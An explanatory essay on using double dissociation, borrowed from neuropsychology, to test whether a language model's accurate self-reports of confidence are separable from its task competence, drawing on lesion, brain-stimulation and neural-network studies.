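# Using double dissociation to test whether language models' self-knowledge is separate from their task competence

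## What dissociation, introspection and competence mean

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users mostly ask it about the world, but they can also ask how sure it is of an answer, how it reached that answer, or whether it will solve a problem it has not yet tried. Its replies to these questions are sometimes accurate. The model may have some ability to track its own workings that is separate from its other skills, so that training could strengthen or damage this ability without affecting the others. Or accurate self-description may be a by-product of being good at the task, so that the two improve and decline together. The difference matters to anyone who uses a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. If the abilities are separate, a model can stay good at the task while getting worse at recognizing its errors, and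 a test that counts only right answers will not detect the change.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injury changes thought and behaviour, test whether two capacities are separate by looking for an injury that impairs one and spares the other. This pattern, called a single dissociation, suggests that the capacities differ, but the impaired one may simply be more demanding, so that any damage would show there first. A double dissociation adds a second injury that spares the first capacity and impairs the other.

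The classic contrast comes from language disorders. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described a patient who could say only "tan" but still understood speech. An autopsy found damage in his left frontal lobe. Carl Wernicke later described patients with damage further back, in the temporal lobe, who spoke fluently but could not understand speech. If understanding were merely easier than speaking, we would not expect to find patients like Wernicke's. The neurology of language has since proved more complicated than either man supposed, but the form of the argument still holds. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named it "double dissociation" in 1955.

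For a language model the injury becomes an intervention, meaning any deliberate change to the model or to the way it runs. A complete result would look like this:

| | Doing the task | Reporting accurately on oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention 1 | spared | impaired |
| Intervention 2 | impaired | spared |

Either row alone is a single dissociation.

### Competence, self-report and introspective access

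Competence is how well a model does the task itself. Researchers score it against the right answer or, if they trained the model to behave in some arbitrary way, against that behaviour. Psychologists call this first-order or Type 1 performance. A self-report is what a model says about its own answer, confidence, reasons or internal state. The term refers only to the output, whether or not any experience underlies it.

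Four invented models show how introspection and competence can combine. Each receives 100 sums and predicts, before answering each one, whether its answer will be correct.

| Model | Sums solved | Failures it forecast | Successes it forecast as failures | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 97 |
| B | 90 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 82 |
| C | 20 | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 94 |
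| D | 20 | 20 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 35 |

Model C is bad at arithmetic but very good at forecasting its own results. This is possible because self-knowledge can be as accurate about failure as about success. A model that outputs "I will get this wrong" and then gets it wrong has made a true self-report. Model B is good at arithmetic but bad at forecasting its results. It predicts failure on one sum in ten whether or not it goes on to fail, so its forecasts carry no information about which sums it will get wrong. Yet 82 of its forecasts are correct because it usually succeeds and usually predicts success, so a useful confidence score has to discount forecasts that are correct by chance.

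An intervention that turned A into B would fill the first row of the earlier table, and one that turned A into C would fill the second. Turning A into D would show only that the intervention had done general damage.

Even Model A's record does not establish introspective access. A self-report has introspective access when it depends on the internal state or process it describes, and not only on cues that anyone could read in the input. Suppose Model A nearly always fails on sums with more than eight digits. It could then predict its failures by counting digits, and so could someone who saw only the questions and knew nothing about the model's internals. The predictions would be accurate without depending on the model's internal state.

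### Human lesions and knowledge of one's own performance

Psychologists call the human version of this capacity metacognition, the evaluation of one's own cognitive processes. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, reviewed research on memory and decision-making and concluded that how accurately people judge their own performance can vary independently of how well they perform.

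In blindsight, some people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but still respond correctly to what is there. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes experiments in which one such patient, D.B., could reach accurately for a target he did not acknowledge seeing and tell an X from an O well above chance. Another patient, G.Y., sometimes expressed high confidence in such judgements, but his confidence barely predicted whether he was right. Researchers dispute the interpretation. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* reports a patient whose awareness and performance moved closely together, and attributes the apparent gap between them in blindsight to how experimenters question patients. *The nature of blindsight* supports a real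 gap, citing an experiment in which G.Y. had to give the opposite of whatever the stimulus showed. He fell to chance, although he could do the ordinary version of the task. This is what one would expect if the information guided his responses but he could not use it deliberately.

A lesion study with confidence ratings comes closer to a clean test. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven people with lesions at the front of the prefrontal cortex, eleven with temporal-lobe lesions and nineteen healthy controls. In a perception task, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the circle with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The program made the choice harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after an error, which kept everyone near 65% correct.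 In a memory task, participants studied 50 words, then picked the studied word from each of a series of pairs and again rated their confidence. Each task had 200 trials.

The researchers measured metacognitive efficiency, a ratio that equals 1 when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as task performance allows. On the perception task, the prefrontal group averaged 0.46, compared with 0.84 for the temporal-lobe group and 0.88 for the controls. The program was partly responsible for the groups' equal accuracy, so the difficulty at which each group reached it is better evidence of preserved competence. The prefrontal patients needed an average difference of 3.7 dots, the temporal-lobe patients 3.9 and the controls 3.5, and these figures did not differ significantly. Average confidence did not differ significantly either, but the prefrontal patients' confidence was less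 closely related to their accuracy.

On the memory task the same patients scored 1.04, close to ideal, so the injury had not impaired self-evaluation in general. Similarly, UC Santa Barbara's *Research Reveals Brain Connections Underlying Accurate Introspection* reports that Benjamin Baird and colleagues studied 60 healthy volunteers and found no correlation between how well people judged their perceptions and how well they judged their memories. "Introspection" may refer to several abilities, and a result about one kind of self-report does not necessarily apply to another.

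The group had only seven patients, and their lesions extended beyond the region of interest. The contrast with the temporal-lobe group was borderline (P = 0.059 on one test, 0.044 on another). Fleming and colleagues also give the usual warning about single dissociations, that judging one's perceptions might just be more demanding than judging one's memories.

The other half of the pattern, a human counterpart of Model C, exists. Earlier studies cited by Fleming and colleagues found that patients with temporal-lobe epilepsy could monitor their memory successfully despite memory difficulties. These patients and the prefrontal group do not together show a double dissociation, because the prefrontal patients became less accurate in judging their own perception, while the epilepsy patients had trouble with a different task, memory. The prefrontal injury left self-evaluation of memory intact. Other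 patient groups provide only part of the missing evidence. *Metamemory experiments in neurological populations*, a review, found that people's accuracy about their own memory tracks the health of their frontal lobes. It also found severe impairment of this accuracy in people with both frontal dysfunction and poor memory, but it is hardest to tell which capacity is failing when both problems are present.

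### Magnetic stimulation and a disputed replication

Researchers who study patients have to work with whatever injuries the patients have, whereas transcranial magnetic stimulation lets them choose the site and use healthy volunteers. A coil held against the scalp delivers magnetic pulses. One pattern of pulses, theta-burst stimulation, can suppress activity in the region under the coil for up to 20 minutes.

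In 2010 Rounis and colleagues applied it to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, in 20 people. A square and a diamond flashed for 33 milliseconds, and participants reported which was on which side and whether their view had been "clear" or "unclear". The program adjusted the contrast to keep them at 75% correct. After real stimulation, the clarity ratings distinguished correct answers from errors less well than after sham stimulation, but participants' ability to tell the shapes apart did not change. This appears to be Intervention 1 in a healthy brain.

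Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) failed to reproduce the original result in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*. They divided 90 volunteers among five stimulation conditions and asked them to rate confidence instead of clarity. They also replaced the sham with real stimulation at the top of the head, since volunteers can easily tell a sham from pulses that make the face twitch. The key measure, metacognitive sensitivity minus task sensitivity, had dropped by about 0.4 in the original study but rose by 0.06 relative to the control site in this one. In a second experiment, they gave 27 people prefrontal stimulation and brought back those whose scores shifted markedly. Of the 17 with usable data, none showed both an impairment after prefrontal stimulation and no change after control stimulation.

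The dispute centered on which participants' data were usable. The sensitivity formula produces erratic results when someone gives nearly the same rating on every trial, so Bor and colleagues removed participants with extreme response rates. That and other exclusions cut the first experiment from 90 people to 53, with only 12 in each of the two groups that mattered most. When they restored the people with extreme rates, a significant effect appeared (one-tailed p = 0.037), though it came more from improvement in the control group than from decline in the prefrontal group. The exclusion rule for extreme rates would have removed 13 of the original study's 20 participants.

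Brian Maniscalco, a member of the original team, and two co-authors replied in *On a 'failed' attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters, 2018). They simulated 1,000 experiments in which stimulation impaired metacognition and 1,000 in which it did not. The false alarm rate was almost the same with exclusions (4.8%) as without them (4.6%). An effect appeared in the full sample and vanished after exclusions, as it had for Bor and colleagues, in 8.9% of the experiments with a real effect and 2.9% of those without. If a real effect and no effect are assumed to be equally likely at the start, the probability of a real effect given this pattern is 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.029), or about 75%.

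In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) rejected the starting point and argued that a score that no longer measures metacognition should be excluded, whatever the effect on error rates. They also considered even odds of a real effect too generous, because the original data show no effect after exclusions either. Two other ways of estimating the same quantity showed no effect even with all participants included (p = 0.66 and 0.65), they reported.

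Their argument about measurement is the stronger one. A likelihood ratio of three is weak evidence in any case, and an effect that depends on the choice of estimator is a poor basis for a conclusion. But in the simulations, the original design and the first replication each had only about a 30 to 40% chance of detecting a real effect, so the failure to find one leaves the 2010 result unconfirmed rather than refuted.

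Later work has not settled the matter. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, analysed data from 21 of the 33 people who completed their experiment and again found no effect on the original task. Prefrontal stimulation did lower metacognitive efficiency when the shapes were illusory, meaning that the viewer's visual system fills them in from partial outlines. Another group had reported in 2016 that prefrontal stimulation improved metacognition. Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, used a weak electric current to lower people's confidence while their accuracy and speed stayed the same. That is a change in overall confidence, and someone who becomes less confident about every answer may still know just as well which ones are wrong.

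### The parts of a language model and how to disturb them

Most of that dispute also applies to language models, where unstable scores, small samples and doubtful control conditions can spoil an experiment just as easily. But researchers can lesion a model far more precisely than a brain, and understanding why requires a rough picture of the model's parts.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something and adds the result back in. The running total at each token's position is the residual stream. If x is the stream at one position on entering a layer, then on leaving it the stream is

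x′ = x + f,

where f is the layer's contribution, computed from the streams at that position and all earlier ones. One trip through all the layers is a forward pass. It ends with a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

When a user asks a model how sure it was of a sum, the model generates its reply in forward passes that run after those that produced the answer. These later passes can use the visible text, including the answer. They can also use the internal vectors at earlier positions, because a part of each layer called attention carries information forward from them. Introspective access is therefore physically possible, but the model could also build a plausible reply from the text alone, and the two kinds of reply may read exactly alike.

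Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Researchers can test successive checkpoints to see whether competence and accurate self-report develop together or one after the other. Because training changes many things at once, this is more like studying a child's development than studying a brain lesion.

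Ablation is the nearest equivalent of a lesion. The researcher removes a component's contribution to the residual stream, by setting f to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. The average is often the gentler choice, because later layers still receive something of roughly the usual size. Steering adds something instead:

x′ = x + αv,

where v is a vector that stands for some concept or tendency and α sets the strength of the push. One common way to find v is to record the stream on texts that express doubt, say, and on texts that express certainty, and subtract one average from the other.

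A researcher can undo either change completely and ask the model the same thousand questions before and after, which a surgeon cannot do with a patient. The experiment still needs a control condition, because pushing the model's activations in any direction may degrade it. Brain stimulation studies can stimulate the top of the head as a control, and the equivalent here is an equally strong push in a direction that should not matter.

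Knowing exactly where damage falls does not settle what its effects mean. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a simulation of blindsight in which researchers shrank the activity of a trained neural network's first layer to a hundredth of its normal size, to imitate an injury to the primary visual cortex. The network still told its stimuli apart well, but its confidence no longer predicted its errors at all. Weakening the input that both capacities share was enough to produce the whole pattern in the first row of the table, without damage to any part reserved for confidence.

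## What a double dissociation proves

If weakening one shared input can look like selective damage to confidence, a researcher has to decide before running an experiment which conclusion it should support. Three conclusions are easy to confuse. The several-factors claim is the most modest. It says that changes in any single quantity inside the model cannot account for both the task score and the self-report score. The stronger independence claim is that a model's self-reports can be good or bad whether its task performance is good or bad, as with the four invented models that forecast their success at sums. The separate-mechanisms claim is that some part of the model contributes to one capacity and not to the other.

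A company deciding whether to trust a model's stated confidence needs to know whether self-knowledge is independent of task competence, and can ignore the mechanism. An engineer trying to find and repair the part that produces bad self-reports needs to know whether the two have separate mechanisms. A double dissociation comes close to proving the several-factors claim, but it is much weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. Most of the dispute over the method is about inferring separate mechanisms from several factors.

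### How one shared resource imitates two capacities

Suppose that a model's answers and self-reports both depend on a single resource, such as the vectors that carry a problem's details from the early layers to the later ones. Suppose also that different ablations remove different amounts of this resource.

| Resource left | Task score | Self-report score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.30 |
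| 30% | 0.15 | 0.25 |

At 70%, the task score has barely moved and the self-report score has collapsed. The damage looks selective even though the model has no part reserved for self-report, because self-report is the more demanding task. To answer correctly, a model only has to rank the right answer above its rivals, by any margin. To judge how likely it is to be right, it also has to register how large the margin is. Damage that shrinks every margin but reverses few of them will leave most answers unchanged and make the confidence estimates inaccurate.

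The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this kind of pattern a resource artefact. In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Martin Davies (2010) discusses Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This difference doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for reading the two.

Shallice also pointed out that the artefact can produce what looks like a double dissociation. The model scores higher on the task than on self-report after a mild ablation that leaves 70% of the resource, but higher on self-report than on the task after a heavy one that leaves 30%. A researcher who compared the two ablations could mistake these opposite results for a double dissociation, even though both come from reducing the same resource.

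Scores should be compared down the columns, between conditions on the same measure, because task and self-report scores have different scales. The heavy ablation produced the lower score on both measures, so the results do not cross over. To avoid comparisons across rows, Shallice required that one condition score higher than the other on the task and lower on self-report.

Teuber's definition instead requires each spared score to be normal, which does not quite solve the problem. If the cut-off for "normal" is 0.85, a model that scores 0.86 counts as spared and one that scores 0.84 counts as impaired, though their scores barely differ. Two such borderline cases can satisfy the definition even if the interventions do not really differ in their effect on one of the measures.

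### Why crossed scores rule out a single process

In *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, Schmidt and Biafora (2023) prove that a crossing is much more informative. They study what people see in brief flashes, but the proof applies to any two scores.

Let p be the amount of some underlying process, T = f(p) the task score and R = g(p) the self-report score. Assume that increasing p never lowers either score. Suppose that T is clearly higher in condition 1 than in condition 2, while R is clearly higher in condition 2 than in condition 1.

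1. If p were no greater in condition 1 than in condition 2, T could not be higher in condition 1. So p is greater in condition 1.
2. If p were no greater in condition 2 than in condition 1, R could not be higher in condition 2. So p is greater in condition 2.
3. These contradict each other, so no single p can determine both scores.

Models B and C from the sums example have this relation, since B was better at the sums and C was better at forecasting its own results. The proof compares the two damaged models directly and doesn't use the undamaged model.

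The argument needs three assumptions. The first, that the scores never fall as the process increases, is mild. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a barometer that sometimes sticks until someone taps the glass. A double dissociation can rely on such a barometer as long as it does not systematically move the wrong way. A single dissociation needs a far better instrument, because a stuck needle looks the same as an unaffected capacity. A model that can only describe its confidence as "low" or "high" has this problem, since its description can stay the same while its confidence changes.

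Even the mild assumption can fail. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards caution. The model forecasts success on every sum when it has too little caution and failure on every sum when it has too much, so its forecasts are best somewhere in between. If caution also makes it recheck its arithmetic, its task score may keep rising throughout. Increasing caution from moderate to extreme would then improve the task score and make self-report worse, so a single quantity would cause both changes.

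The scores must also have a known polarity, meaning that the researcher knows whether each one rises or falls as the process increases, and the functions f and g must stay the same across conditions. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can change these functions. If it teaches a model to write "I am certain" after every answer, the model's internal signal of doubt may be intact, but how that signal affects its words has changed. This change counts as a second factor, so the claim that there are several factors still holds. But the factor is only a habit of phrasing, which is rarely what such an experiment is meant to find.

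Under the theorem, a double dissociation shows only that the two measures do not rest on the same single cue. Schmidt and Biafora describe each measure as drawing on a set of cues, and the two sets may still overlap almost entirely. They also describe an experiment by Koster and colleagues in which two measures of how people saw the same flash changed in opposite directions. In the experiment, 24 practised observers tried to tell whether a shape flashed briefly before a mask was a square or a diamond. The mask was itself a shape. As the delay before it grew, the observers on average became worse at telling the shapes apart, but when the two shapes differed, they more often reported seeing one rotate into the other.

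Schmidt and Biafora call double dissociations "contagious" because, once one score rises and another falls, any third score that clearly changes must form a double dissociation with one of them. A researcher who asks a model for its confidence, its reasons and a forecast of its success, and then compares every pair of scores, is likely to find a double dissociation. The researcher should specify in advance which self-report the claim is about.

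### Reversed association and the state-trace plot

In 1988 the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern that does not depend on knowing whether a process helps or harms each capacity. In a reversed association, two scores move together across one pair of conditions and in opposite directions across another. A single process cannot produce this pattern even if it helps one capacity and harms the other, because the scores would then never rise or fall together.

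The pattern is easiest to see on a state-trace plot, which plots one score against the other, with one point per condition. Here are the four models again. A model's self-report score is the share of its failures that it forecast, minus the share of its successes that it wrongly forecast as failures. Model A, for example, scores 9/10 − 2/90 = 0.88.

```
Self-report score
0.9 |        C                           A
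0.6 |
0.3 |
0.0 |        D                           B
    +----------------------------------------
    0.0     0.2     0.4     0.6     0.8     1.0
                                     Task score
```

Without Model D, a single process could explain the other three models if more of it helped the task and harmed self-report. Willingness to commit to an answer is one candidate. A model with very little of it leaves most sums unanswered, which lowers its task score, but forecasts its results well (C). A model with a moderate amount gives good answers and good forecasts (A). A model with too much still gives good answers, but its forecasts no longer track its results (B). As willingness increases, the path runs along the top of the plot from C to A and then drops to B. Its only rise is 0.03 between C and A, which could easily be noise.

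Model D rules this out. Both scores fall from A to D, but they move in opposite directions from B to C, so no curve that only rises or only falls can pass through all four points. The design should therefore include an intervention that damages everything. With it, the four conditions also fill all four corners of the plot, as the independence claim requires.

A single control with opposite effects has produced a double dissociation in a neural network. Davies describes work by Christopher Kello and colleagues, who trained a network on a set of items, most of them regular and some of them exceptions, until it got every one right. They then changed one number, the gain, which multiplies the input to the network's intermediate units. With low gain, the network did better on new items than on exceptions, and with high gain it did the reverse. Anyone who saw only the two damaged networks might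 have concluded that they had separate systems for rules and exceptions.

More than four points are better, because a whole curve is harder to dismiss than a single crossing. Schmidt and colleagues recommend varying an intervention in steps and looking for a stretch where the curve slopes downward. They also describe a way to produce a downward slope deliberately. In priming, a flash that people barely notice speeds up or slows down their response to the next image. Priming grows with the delay between the flash and the image that masks it. The contrast of the mask changes how well people see the flash but ideally does not affect priming. By choosing the contrast separately for each delay, Biafora and Schmidt made priming by colour increase while people's ability to tell the colours apart declined. A researcher could similarly combine two controls on a language model, such as the size of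 an ablation and the strength of a steering vector, as long as each affects mainly one of the scores.

### Double dissociations in networks without matching modules

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, credits Dunn and Kirsner's 1988 paper with showing that double dissociation does not generally justify inferring the existence of modules, the self-contained components that many neuropsychologists hoped to find. Later work with artificial neural networks produced concrete cases where this inference fails.

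The best known example is in Plaut (1995), *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. Plaut used a network that went from a word's spelling to its meaning, represented as a set of features. The network had two groups of connections. The feed-forward pathway produced a rough version of the meaning, and the recurrent pathway ran in a loop that brought it closer to the exact meaning. Both concrete and abstract words used both pathways.

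Davies reports that removing 20% of the network's feed-forward connections severely impaired its reading of abstract words and left concrete words relatively intact. Removing 70% of the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Neuropsychologists have described patients with each of these problems. The network has no separate module for either kind of word, although the usual reasoning would infer one for each. *Commentary on Thomas*, a later discussion of such models, attributes the result to concrete words having more features, which let them make better use of the recurrent connections and depend less on the feed-forward ones.

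A few lines of arithmetic show how general this is. Let a and b be the health of two components, both equal to 1 in the intact model, and suppose that

task score = 0.8a + 0.2b
self-report score = 0.2a + 0.8b.

Halving *a* gives a task score of 0.6 and a self-report score of 0.9. Halving *b* reverses the two scores. This is a perfect crossover, so the theorem applies and there are two factors, but each component serves both capacities. Davies calls such cases complementary resource artefacts. In a language model, *a* might be the quality of the information about the problem and *b* the ability to compare several candidate answers, neither of which is a faculty of introspection.

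Bullinaria thinks his disagreement with Plaut is largely about terminology. He and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that networks in which every unit contributes to every job produce only single dissociations, with regular items surviving damage better than irregular ones. Very small networks can seem to produce double dissociations, but only because single units act as modules. He allows one exception, which is that damage to the whole network can doubly dissociate common irregular items from rare regular ones, because frequent practice protects an item as regularity does. Plaut's network is different because its two pathways do different jobs.

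Whether Plaut's network has modules depends partly on what counts as a module. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a module strictly, as a system that works on its own with restricted access to information from elsewhere. According to Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, Shallice thought this definition too rigid for neuropsychology and asked only for subsystems that operate on at least partly different principles. The network's pathways arguably meet that standard, but they do not correspond to concrete and abstract words, so a researcher who named them after the impaired tasks would have misdescribed the network.

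Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried a simpler design with only spelling units, meaning units and two sets of connections. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage between spelling and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the recurrent connections produced only the concrete-word deficit. They used a lenient criterion, counting a copy as impaired on one kind of word if it did worse on that kind by any margin. Shallice warned against this comparison across rows, so the result is better evidence that the effects of random damage vary than that there is a crossover between capacities.

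A double dissociation can occur even in a system that does not divide into parts. Shallice's example, again from Davies, is a pair of patients with blind spots in different places. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other sees well at 15 but not at 9. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet the cells that handle the two locations belong to one continuous map. A language model's activations may also be continuous. An ablation that removes a model's knowledge of chemistry and another that removes its knowledge of medieval history could doubly dissociate without showing that the model has a separate part for each subject.

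In one study of human memory, the interference came from the material. In the dominant theory of working memory, words and spatial positions have separate short-term stores. Guérard and Tremblay asked people to remember the order of seven words or seven dots on a screen while either repeating letters aloud or tapping a pattern by hand. Repeating letters harmed memory for the words but not the dots, while tapping harmed memory for the dots and, to a smaller extent, the words, so the double dissociation was imperfect.

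In *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, Poirier, Yearsley and colleagues (2018) reproduced the main pattern with a model that has no separate stores for words and positions. The model represents each item as a list of features, and a distracting activity overwrites some of them. They estimated that tapping overwrote about 3.5 features and talking about 7.3, with roughly 7.6 more overwritten when the distraction resembled the material. The data favoured the model with this extra overwriting over one without it by more than 99 to 1.

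That ratio is less impressive than it looks because it compares two versions of the single-store model, not a single-store model with a separate-store one. Poirier and colleagues also assumed the resemblance between tasks, and they acknowledge that some of the control processes missing from their model might correspond to the old modules. Still, their simulation shows that separate stores are not the only explanation. It also suggests that a language model should give its answers and its confidence in the same format. If it gives answers in words and confidence in numbers, an intervention that garbles numbers will impair self-report and spare the task, but the researcher will have found only a problem with numbers.

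Dissociations can also fail to reveal modules that do exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a case study in which researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system whose parts they knew. They concluded that double dissociations typically do not expose the actual modules.

### Dissociations by chance

The interventions described so far each had a systematic effect, but random damage can also produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with 200 intermediate units to turn English nouns into plurals and verbs into the past tense, using the same connections for all the words. They then made 1,065 separate lesions to the same trained network, each deleting a random 3% of the connections. Some lesions spared irregular nouns and harmed regular verbs, while others of the same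 severity did the reverse.

Juola and Plunkett regard these cases as "simply the expected tails of a standard bell curve". Most lesions did moderate damage to everything. A neurologist who writes up only the striking patients would likewise report only the tails. Part of the spread, though, arises because the intact network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so losing one lowered its score by 5% of the baseline.

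A follow-up by Plunkett and Bandelow in 2006, which Davies describes, puts a figure on the risk. They made 13,720 random lesions to a similar network. They counted a skill as intact if it stayed at 95% or more of its original level, and as impaired if it fell to 50% or less. By this standard 126 networks kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and a single network did the opposite. The probability that two networks picked at random form a double dissociation is then

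2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720),

or about 1.3 in a million.

Chance is a poor explanation for a double dissociation if the researcher chose the pair of interventions in advance, but a much better one if the researcher found the pair by searching. The 13,720 lesions contained 126 such pairs, and a large language model has thousands of components that a researcher could ablate individually. Retesting the selected pair on new questions guards against noise in the scores, but it might not expose a chance dissociation, because the unusual lesions may really have had the effects they appeared to have. In addition to running statistical tests on each score, the researcher also has to make many random ablations of the same size and see how often they produce a crossing as large.

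Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single-route network produces one of the two dissociations much more often than the other, while an account with separate modules does not predict this imbalance. If random ablations of a language model often impaired self-report alone but almost never impaired the task alone, that would suggest that one system performs the task and produces self-report as a fragile by-product.

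### From patients to copies of a model

Inferences from patients to the normal mind also rest on assumptions that Alfonso Caramazza set out in 1986. One is that damage can weaken or remove a component but cannot add one or reorganize the rest, so whatever the patient can still do depends on the components that remain. Another is that all healthy people share the same basic architecture, so one patient's deficit can be combined with another's. Caramazza did not assume that patients' injuries were alike, and he argued against averaging results across patients whose damage might differ in ways that matter.

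Shared architecture is the easiest assumption to satisfy for a language model. Copies of the weights are identical, so a researcher can apply both interventions to the same model and repeat each exactly. Juola and Plunkett saw this as an advantage of networks over patients, because a network's developers can repeat the damage until they know its average effect.

The advantage disappears when the two halves of a double dissociation come from different models. Even networks with the same layout may divide up their work differently during training. Plaut and colleagues used this possibility to explain why some patients who lose their knowledge of word meanings can still read irregular words aloud. They proposed that these patients had relied less on meaning before they fell ill. Max Coltheart, a leading defender of the traditional method, called the explanation circular, since there may be no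 independent evidence of how a patient read before the injury. Researchers can still test a language model's undamaged weights, so they have little excuse for taking impaired self-report from one company's model and impaired task performance from another's, then presenting the pair as a fact about language models in general.

The assumption that damage only removes function holds less well. Ablation comes closest to meeting it, but removing a component can give later layers inputs outside their normal range, and the resulting errors may come more from those inputs than from the loss of the component. Steering adds something by definition. If a steered model reports doubt about everything, steering may have strengthened its internal doubt signal or only made it more likely to write about doubt.

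Fine-tuning is the hardest to defend as a lesion, because it changes many weights at once and the model learns during it. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words and then retrained it. Immediately after the damage, word frequency affected the network's reading of irregular words only slightly more than its reading of regular ones. Retraining turned this small difference into a strong dissociation. If they had tested the network only at the end, they might have attributed the whole effect to the damage. A researcher who fine-tunes a model and finds its self-reports impaired should test it at several checkpoints and not assume that the final pattern shows how the original model worked.

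A patient may also perform a task normally by using a new method. Davies notes that this is compatible with the subtraction assumption as long as the method uses parts that were already there. Similarly, a language model that loses access to its internal signal of doubt could judge its answers by rereading them, as an outsider would. Its self-report score may then stay the same even though the capacity being tested is gone.

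### Inference to the best explanation

Defenders of double dissociation accept most of this but reply that they never needed a proof. Teuber once wrote that a double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof", but in 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz described the inference as logically insufficient. Shallice, whose work did much to establish the method, complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat explanations based on separate subsystems almost as if logic required them. Alan Baddeley, who helped develop the theory of separate memory stores, titled a 2003 paper "Double dissociations: Not magic but still useful".

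Davies thinks critics have attacked a rule that few practitioners held. He notes that researchers publish papers questioning what double dissociations show, such as Dunn and Kirsner's (2003) editorial *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, but don't publish similar papers about reaction times. No psychological evidence logically entails a theory. Following Coltheart, he describes the reasoning as inference to the best explanation, in which a researcher lists the serious candidates and asks how probable each is given all the evidence and how much each would explain. On this view, Plaut's network added a candidate to the list but did not refute the method.

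Suppose a double dissociation is ten times as probable if a model has separate mechanisms for self-knowledge and task competence as it is if the model has only one. By Bayes' theorem, someone who started with odds of 20 to 1 against separate mechanisms should end with odds of 2 to 1 against. The result shifts the odds considerably but doesn't settle the question. It shifts them less if the interventions were found through a long search, because a search makes the pattern more probable under either theory.

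Chater is more sceptical and concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for uncovering the structure of the mind. But, much like Davies, he wants researchers to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence. In practice, they disagree about how much a double dissociation adds when little else is known. In that situation, it probably adds little to claims about mechanisms in language models, because Plaut's kind of explanation is always available and large networks often use the same parts for different tasks.

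Failing to find a double dissociation proves even less. Coltheart points out that two separate components may lie so close together in the brain that any injury damages both, and a theory of how the mind works doesn't cover where its parts are. The equivalent in a language model would be two mechanisms that use the same layers. If a researcher's ablations always lower both self-knowledge and task scores, the two abilities may depend on one mechanism, or the ablations may be too coarse to separate two.

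The best argument for the method is that it has provided evidence against particular theories. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM, whose surgeons had removed parts of both temporal lobes, fitted this view because he could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice studied KF, a man with a head injury who, when given two digits, could recall only the first. KF learned pairs of words normally. When Warrington first described the case, Shallice told her it was "theoretically impossible". Long-term memory evidently had a route that did not depend on the store KF had lost. Psychologists could see that this undermined the old theory without agreeing on what a module is.

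A common-sense theory of self-report has the same structure as the old theory of memory. It says that a model first works out an answer and then inspects its working, so self-report requires everything the task requires and more. An intervention that impairs only self-report fits this theory, just as HM's case fitted the old one. The equivalent of KF's case would be an intervention that severely impairs the model's answers but leaves its self-reports accurate. That would be serious evidence against the theory, unless the model had been predicting its failures from the questions alone, without inspecting its working.

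## Choosing a self-report task that needs inside information

Suppose that one ablation ruins a model's arithmetic but spares its forecasts of which sums it will get wrong, and that another does the reverse. If the model makes its forecasts by counting digits, this is a real double dissociation, but it separates doing sums from judging how hard a sum looks. Judging difficulty this way is another task competence and requires no self-knowledge. A researcher cannot detect this problem from the scores alone, so they have to rule it out in advance by asking a question that the model cannot answer equally well from the input alone.

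### Comparing the model with an observer

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* about a drunken woman who accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the reported emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. In another experiment, people reported how much certain words had influenced their later word associations. Their reports resembled the guesses of observers who had only read about the experiment, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the true effects.

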